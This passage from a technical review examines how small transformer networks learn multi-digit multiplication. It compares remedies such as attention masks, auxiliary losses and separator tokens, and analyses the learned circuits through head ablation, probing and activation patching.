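*Making Transformers Logical* describes a change to the network instead of the text. The researchers drew up a map of which tokens should attend to each other, with the digit pairs that form partial products marked as open and the rest as closed. They built this map into the attention scores as a mask $M$ with one adjustable number per pair of tokens:

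$\text{attention weights} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\dfrac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \log \sigma(M)\right)$.

$QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$ contains the usual attention scores, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding $\log \sigma(M)$ multiplies each weight by $\sigma(M)$ before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. An entry of 5 in $M$ leaves a weight almost unchanged, while an entry of −5 cuts it to less than 1% of its size. Training can change the entries, so a closed connection can reopen.

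The researchers trained six-layer networks on 30,000 three-digit products. The networks produced all the answer digits at once, so they could not benefit from the order of the digits or from earlier answer digits.

| Network | Products right | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% | 71.6% |
| Same map, built into the starting weights (two methods) | 10.0% and 9.7% | 74.3% and 74.0% |
| Same map, as a mask | 77.5% | 95.8% |

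These are averages over five seeds. Building the map into the starting weights hardly helped, probably because training soon overwrote it. In tests on simpler logical tasks, such patterns had largely disappeared after ten epochs, while the mask had barely changed.

The mask is in some ways a cleaner test of Bai and colleagues' diagnosis than the auxiliary loss. It specifies which digits to combine but not what to compute from them, and it does not reward partial results. But the main experiment uses three-digit products, which So and colleagues' networks learned from answers alone when they had enough examples. For these products, the mask mainly reduces the amount of data required.

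In a further experiment with longer numbers, the researchers trained on products of several lengths together, using a small extra network to generate a mask for each length. On four-digit products, the network with the mask got 99.6% right and the standard one got 0.12%. The standard network may have been a weak baseline, though, because it got only 44% of individual digits right, compared with 81% for Bai and colleagues' failed network.

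As with the auxiliary loss, someone has to know the structure of the task in advance. *Making Transformers Logical* acknowledges this as an "oracle assumption".

### What a successful remedy shows about the cause

| Change | What it supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps deleted gradually (Bai and colleagues; Deng and colleagues) | intermediate values, written out at first | 100% on 4 × 4 digits; 99% on 9 × 9 |
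| Auxiliary loss (Bai and colleagues) | intermediate values as internal targets | 99% on 4 × 4 |
| Reversed answers, more layers and simple examples (Qiu and colleagues) | a better order, computing room and balanced data | over 99.9% on 5 × 5 |
| Mask (*Making Transformers Logical*) | which digits to combine | 77.5% on 3 × 3 with little data |
| Partial products written, but no subtotals (Kasliwal) | some of the intermediate values | 11.2% on products of up to 3 × 2 |

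If a change in training lets a network of the same size learn multiplication, the network was already large enough, but this doesn't necessarily show why the earlier training failed. The steps and the auxiliary loss both provide intermediate values, but Qiu and colleagues' network learned longer products without them, so a lack of intermediate values can't by itself explain why answer-only training fails.

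Most of these results fit one explanation. Each successful change either rewards the network for learning part of the method, which training on answers alone hardly does, or reduces how much it has to discover at once. The auxiliary loss gives credit for a single partial product, written steps split the calculation into small pieces, and single-digit factors let the network train on one row at a time. The mask reduces the number of digit combinations that the network has to try. But researchers found these changes separately and the explanation was fitted to them afterwards, so it has weaker support than if it had predicted them.

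The studies also can't be compared directly because they differ in number length, network size, number of examples and learning rate. A controlled test would start from Bai and colleagues' failed network and add one change at a time, with the same number of training steps and several seeds for each version. Adding single-digit factors to the training data would be especially informative. If that alone taught the network to multiply, the original failure would have come from the choice of examples rather than a general inability of gradient descent to connect distant digits.

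## Circuit analysis of networks that learned to multiply

Researchers have looked inside several networks that multiply successfully to find out how they do it. The simplest of these networks multiply a long number by a single digit, so each column holds just one partial product.

### One partial product per column

Qiu and colleagues analysed one-layer networks of this kind in 2024 and again in 2026. The two papers share three authors and much of their data. For plain answers, both list the same accuracies for networks with one to six heads, from 66.2% to 91.2%, even though the 2024 networks were trained for 2,000 steps and tested on a million products, while the 2026 figures are for 5,000 steps and 10,000 test products. The later paper therefore probably reprints the earlier results and does not confirm them independently. It adds the measured losses when single heads are ablated, as well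 as networks for longer numbers.

When the network writes the units digit first, one of its three heads reads the digit in the current column and another reads the digit in the column before it. The third mostly attends to answer digits the network has already written.

The hundreds digit of 47134 × 9 = 424206 shows how these readings could fit together. The hundreds column gives 1 × 9 = 9. The tens column gives 3 × 9 = 27, which by itself would carry 2. But the network has written 0 for the tens digit, so the units must have carried 3, raising the total to 30. The carry into the hundreds is therefore 3, and 9 + 3 = 12 gives the digit 2.

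Qiu and colleagues identify what the heads read but not the arithmetic the MLP does with it, so this calculation is only a possible account. It would always work for a single-digit multiplier, because the carry never exceeds 8 and so the written digit and the column's own product fully determine the carry, which is not the case in four-digit products.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether different heads handle different sub-tasks by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring the loss on questions that depend on a particular sub-task.

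| Head removed | Loss on single-digit products | Loss on carries | Loss on columns that receive a carry and pass one on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each sub-task depends most on one head. The paper calls all the smaller increases in loss "minor", which understates them. A loss of 1.258 means the network typically gives the right digit a probability of about 28%, down from over 99%. Every head matters for every sub-task, so assigning one job to each head is a simplification.

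Networks trained with other seeds or another optimizer behaved similarly, and networks for 10-digit and 15-digit numbers showed the same kind of attention pattern. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that training converges on one algorithm. Similar attention patterns mean that the heads read the same digits, but the MLPs could still combine them differently.

### Where two rows overlap

The same one-layer design fails once a column has more than one partial product. In the 2024 paper, Qiu and colleagues varied only some digits of a five-digit multiplier and set the rest to zero. If only the first and last digits vary, as in 70004, long multiplication produces two rows that overlap in just columns 4 and 5.

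| Column of the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last digits vary | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 34.4% | 42.5% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| All five digits vary | 100% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 10.5% | 11.9% | 32.5% | 99.5% |

These networks write the units digit first. In the top row, they handle carries well on both sides of the overlap and fail only inside it. When all five digits vary, they perform poorly everywhere except at the two ends, and at chance in most of the middle.

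Even the second column of an ordinary product, $a_1 b_0 + a_0 b_1$, depends on four digits, so a single layer would have to handle 10,000 possible combinations. With two layers, a network could multiply the digits in the first and add the products in the second.

### The attention tree

Bai and colleagues found such a division in their two-layer network, which learned four-digit multiplication from written steps that were removed during training. In the first layer, a head attends to one digit of each number and stores the pair at its own position. In the second layer, when the network is about to write an answer digit, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. These connections form a tree, with the answer digit at the top, the stored pairs below it and the input digits at the bottom.

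For the hundreds digit $c_2$ of 8331 × 5015, the network needs six of the 16 pairs.

| Column | Pairs of digits | Products | Running column total | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_0 b_0$ | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | $a_1 b_0$, $a_0 b_1$ | 3 × 5 = 15, 1 × 1 = 1 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | $a_2 b_0$, $a_1 b_1$, $a_0 b_2$ | 3 × 5 = 15, 3 × 1 = 3, 1 × 0 = 0 | 18 + 1 = 19 | 9 |

A head cannot read ahead, so it can store a pair only once the network has read both digits. The network reads both numbers starting from the units digit, so it can have all six pairs stored by the time it has read $b_2$, the 0 in 5015. It predicts $c_2$ several tokens later. Each position has four first-layer heads, so one position could hold several pairs.

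After the attention step, the MLP at a storage position can look up the product of the pair it holds. The second layer then receives products and mostly has to add them. It could even handle the carry in the same step by giving each lower column a tenth of the weight of the next higher one. For $c_2$ this gives

$18 + \dfrac{16}{10} + \dfrac{5}{100} = 19.65$,

and rounding down gives the running total, 19. The rule holds for every column, since dividing by 10 and rounding down at each column gives the same result as rounding down once at the end. The attention tree is compatible with this method, but also with one that works out the carry separately.

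The linear probe for the running column total made only small errors on this network, which supports the idea that the network has gathered the right products. The small errors are weaker evidence that it has computed the total exactly. If the vector kept fractions, such as 19.65 instead of 19, a probe that always subtracted a half would still be off by only about a quarter on average.

Changing one input digit at a time exposed the gaps in the failed network, but it is less informative here, because a network that gets every test product right must respond to every digit that matters. The attention patterns suggest a likely route for this information, but they don't show that the network uses a pair stored at a particular position. Activation patching could test that. If the network does use the pair, replacing a stored 3 × 5 with 3 × 6 should raise the running total of column 2 by 3 and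 change $c_2$ from 9 to 2.

### Sums of digit vectors

An attention head cannot multiply two digits. It outputs a weighted sum of vectors, so a head that puts 60% of its weight on one digit and 40% on the other outputs

$0.6\, u_a + 0.4\, u_b$,

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the (linearly transformed) vectors for the two digits. The 100 possible pairs give up to 100 points. Together they look like a large copy of the pattern formed by the ten digits, with a smaller copy of that pattern around each of its points. Mathematicians call the set of all sums of one element from each of two sets a Minkowski sum. Bai and colleagues found this shape in the outputs of the attention heads.

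The MLP can get the product from such a point only if pairs of digits with different products give different points, which depends on how the network arranges the digits. If the digits lay evenly spaced on a straight line in order of size and the head weighted both digits of a pair equally, 3 and 5 would give the same point as 4 and 4, although the products are 15 and 16.

In Bai and colleagues' network, the digits form two stacked pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, sit one directly above the other, so a digit's position around its pentagon gives its remainder after division by 5. The remainder and the pentagon together identify the digit.

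Even with this arrangement, a head that weighted both digits equally and used nothing else would map some pairs with different products to the same point. For example, 0 and 1 would give the same point as 5 and 6, but unequal weights separate these pairs, whose products are 0 and 30.

Bai and colleagues measured the pattern by fitting waves to sets of ten numbers, one for each digit. The fit had six terms: a constant, a sine and a cosine that repeat every ten digits, a sine and a cosine that repeat every five, and a term that alternates between even and odd digits. They report the typical $R^2$, the share of the variation that these terms explain.

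| Part of the network | Median $R^2$ with six terms |
|---|---|
| Vectors for the digit tokens | 0.84 |
| Output weights of the last MLP | 0.95 |
| Vectors after the last layer | 0.99 |

A fit with six terms can explain much of the variation in any ten numbers. For random numbers, $R^2$ would average about 0.56, so 0.84 is a moderate result and 0.99 a strong one. The three figures are also not independent. Bai and colleagues expressed the weights and the final vectors in terms of the digit tokens' vectors before fitting them, so any wave pattern in the tokens' vectors carries over to both.

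They also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining waves. The full set has ten independent terms, which can fit any ten numbers exactly, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the pattern.

### The network trained with an auxiliary loss

Training the network to predict the running column totals led to a similar solution. Its first layer forms the same kind of tree, in which heads attend to the pairs of digits that each column needs. But one of its second-layer heads attends at once to all the digits up to the current column in both numbers. For $c_2$, these are $a_0$ to $a_2$ and $b_0$ to $b_2$.

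Bai and colleagues conclude from attention patterns that the two networks use similar but not necessarily identical mechanisms. These patterns do not show what the new head contributes. Its output alone could not give the column total, because a sum of separate digit vectors does not record which digits to multiply together. The head might collect pairs that the first layer stored at the positions of the second number's digits, or it might duplicate part of what the tree computes. Removing the head would show whether the network depends on it.

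### A space between the digits

Bai and colleagues' networks write the units digit first. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026), Sama Satariyan, Raphael Cousin and Gérard Biau used the harder order, with the highest digit first and no written steps. They trained a transformer with six layers, four heads and 4.8 million parameters from random weights on a million four-digit products. They padded shorter numbers with zeros and put a space between all the symbols, so 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 became

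```
8 3 3 1 * 5 0 1 5 = 4 1 7 7 9 9 6 5
```

Each space is a separate token. Three networks trained on this format with different seeds got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right. A network trained on the same products without spaces got 1%, although its published curves cover 200,000 training steps, twice as many as the others. A network trained with the intermediate steps written out reached 100% within 13,000 training steps.

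The failure without spaces shows that more examples are not enough. Satariyan and colleagues used about 12 times as many products as Bai and colleagues, in a network with three times as many layers, and got the same 1%. They ran this version only once, so it may not always fail.

They also balanced the training data by the number of columns that receive a non-zero carry, from none to seven. A calculation from digit frequencies suggests that an average random product has about six such columns and that roughly a third of all products have seven, although they write that random data contain few products with many carries. The balancing therefore mostly adds easy products with small digits and zeros, such as 1021 × 1022, which has no carries. These easy products may help for the same reason as the single-digit factors that Qiu and colleagues added. If the 2,000 test products came from the same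 balanced mix, the score on random products could be lower than 89%.

The spaces help, but the reason is less clear. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces, the vector at one answer digit has to represent that digit and also predict the next. With spaces, the network predicts each digit from the space before it, whose vector doesn't also have to represent a digit. Satariyan and colleagues consider this the likely reason, and call the space before a digit its prediction slot.

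But the spaces also lengthen the example from 18 tokens to 35, which gives the network more places to store intermediate results. Four positions instead of two have access to the whole question before the network writes its first answer digit. To separate these explanations, Satariyan and colleagues propose training networks with spaces only in the question, only in the answer, or with a different filler token.

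The network learns much better with the spaces, even though they roughly double the distance between digits that belong together. This counts against the idea that attention fails because the tokens are distant, which Wei called absurd because attention was built to connect distant tokens.

### The middle columns come last

In all three networks with spaces, the columns became accurate from the outside in, starting with 0 and 7, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. Without spaces, the middle columns never became accurate. A network with a middling score has therefore solved several columns almost completely and still fails on a few.

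Satariyan and colleagues call this carry-chain order, but carries run from column 0 up to column 7, and column 7 was among the first. They also attribute the order to the number of partial products, which they count as one for column 7 and four for column 4. The column rule gives none for column 7 and three for column 4. The order still roughly fits the number of partial products, since the middle columns have the most, and the leading digits of the two numbers already narrow down the highest digits of the answer.

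### A carry stored as an angle

Satariyan and colleagues focused their analysis of the network with spaces on the prediction slots. They recorded the vectors there after every layer and looked for the directions in which the vectors varied most. After the fourth layer, the vectors for a middle column form a ring, ordered by the carry that enters the column, from 0 to 30. Each carry therefore corresponds to an angle, as on a dial.

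Products with few carries fill only part of the ring. Products with no carries, such as 1021 × 1022, sit on a short arc, while products such as 5176 × 9739, in which seven columns receive a carry, cover nearly the whole ring. As the researchers acknowledge, this difference gives no further evidence about the encoding, because a group of products with many different carries occupies more positions. The lowest columns also form arcs, since they can receive only a few different carries.

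After the last layer, the points group by answer digit and no longer line up by carry. By then, the network has combined the carry with the column's partial products.

In this network, the vectors for the tokens 0 to 9 lie on one circle in order of value, with the space at the centre, instead of on two pentagons. The plot shows only the two main directions, so other patterns could exist alongside the circle. The arrangement affects which errors to expect. On the circle, a small deviation turns a 6 into a 5 or a 7, while on the stacked pentagons a digit's nearest neighbours are 4, 5 or 6 away in value.

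### Moving a carry between questions

A ring sorted by carry could be a by-product that the network never uses. To test this, Satariyan and colleagues applied activation patching to pairs of multiplications whose partial products in a column have the same or nearly the same sum but whose incoming carries differ. For example, the partial products in column 3 might add up to 83 in both, so that an incoming carry of 10 gives a total of 93 and the digit 3, while a carry of 5 gives 88 and the digit 8. If copying the vector at the prediction slot from the second multiplication into the first changes the predicted digit from 3 to 8, the vector contained the carry information the network needed.

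| Layer after which they copied the vector | Column 3 digits that changed to match the new carry |
|---|---|
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 84% |

After the first two layers, copying a vector from any one position changed at most 11% of the digits. Copying after the sixth and last layer is uninformative because that vector alone determines the output. The 84% is the best result and comes from one middle column in the best network.

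The pairs had to be matched. When the researchers instead copied the average vector of all products with a given carry, the column 4 digit changed as predicted only about 10% of the time, which is chance level, compared with 85–95% for matched pairs (copied at every layer). The average mixes products with different column sums, which obscures the answer.

In another test, they varied the difference between the two carries and copied the slot's vector after the fifth layer. A carry that is smaller by 3 should lower the digit by 3, wrapping from 0 to 9. In column 3, the digit changed by the right amount in 95–100% of cases, and columns 1, 2 and 7 behaved similarly. These rates are higher than the 84% for the same column, probably in part because this test compares the new digit with the one the network wrote before, even if that digit was wrong. The results also average over two networks.

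A successful transfer could mean that the slot holds either the carry or the column total, since the partial products have the same sum in both questions. Satariyan and colleagues point this out and propose a test with pairs of questions whose sums differ. Suppose the partial products add up to 83 in the first question, with a carry of 10, and 86 in the second, with a carry of 5. If the vector copied from the second question contains only the carry, the first question's digit becomes 8, from 83 + 5. If it contains the total, the digit becomes 1, from 86 + 5.

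At the fourth layer, the slot seems to hold the carry, because the points on the ring are ordered by carry even though their column sums differ. By the fifth layer, where the transfer works best, the slot may already hold the total or the digit itself.

The problem is most extreme in column 7, which has no partial products, so its digit is the carry. Patching its slot at any layer from the second onwards transfers the digit every time, but any network that writes the correct leading digit early would pass this test, however it found that digit.

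### A carry that arrives by way of a neighbour

The carry takes a different route in column 4. Copying the vector at column 4's own prediction slot has no effect until after the fifth layer, and even then only 15% of digits follow the new carry. After the third and fourth layers, copying the vector at column 5's prediction slot has the largest effect, changing the column 4 digit in 36–39% of cases.

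The order of writing makes this plausible. The network writes column 5 before column 4. To get column 5 right, it needs the carry out of column 4, which depends on the carry into column 4. It therefore has to compute something about the carry into column 4 at column 5's slot, and it can read that information from there when it writes column 4. Satariyan and colleagues report the same kind of relay for column 5, through column 6's slot.

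The percentages show that column 4 reads from its neighbour, but copying one vector usually wasn't enough to change the digit. The network may hold the carry at several positions at once, so that replacing one copy leaves the others intact. Patching both slots together would test this. The researchers also haven't identified the heads that move the carry, so the relay finding locates the information but doesn't yet explain how the network computes it.

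The remaining errors also seem to come from the carry. They occur mostly in columns 3 and 4, and the wrong digit is almost always one too high or one too low. A carry that is off by 1 would cause this, but so would a small deviation on the circle of digits. If the network estimates a weighted sum like the one in the $c_2$ example and rounds it, the carry would be off by exactly 1 when the sum is close to a whole number. The errors should then cluster in products where the lower columns come close to producing another carry, which could be checked in the saved predictions.

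### Comparing the circuits

| | Qiu and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Satariyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 5 × 1 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 4 × 4 digits |
| Layers | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Answer order in the analysed network | units first | units first | highest first |
| Accuracy | over 99% | 100% | 78–89% |
| What the analysis traces | three heads with different jobs | how the network gathers pairs of digits | where the network holds the carry |
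| Main evidence | removing heads | attention patterns, probe, digit swaps | patching |

The accounts of the four-digit networks cover different halves of the calculation. The attention tree explains how the partial products could reach the right column, while the ring and the patching concern what happens to the carry afterwards. The networks may not share a method, since they have different depths and write the digits in opposite orders. Nobody has looked for a ring in Bai and colleagues' network or traced the digit pairs in the one with spaces.

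Both networks had positions that held no digits. Bai and colleagues put a few separator signs between the question and the answer, and Satariyan and colleagues had the spaces. Theory suggests that such positions can help. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a way of removing written steps from parity examples by replacing them with padding, so that the network keeps those positions for its own intermediate results. But Bai and colleagues' failed network had the same separator signs and still got 1% of products right, so extra positions are not sufficient, at least not when there are only a few and they all come before the answer.

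All these results come from small networks trained only on arithmetic. Large pretrained models appear to rely on heuristics instead. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that these models combine many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180. However, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds.
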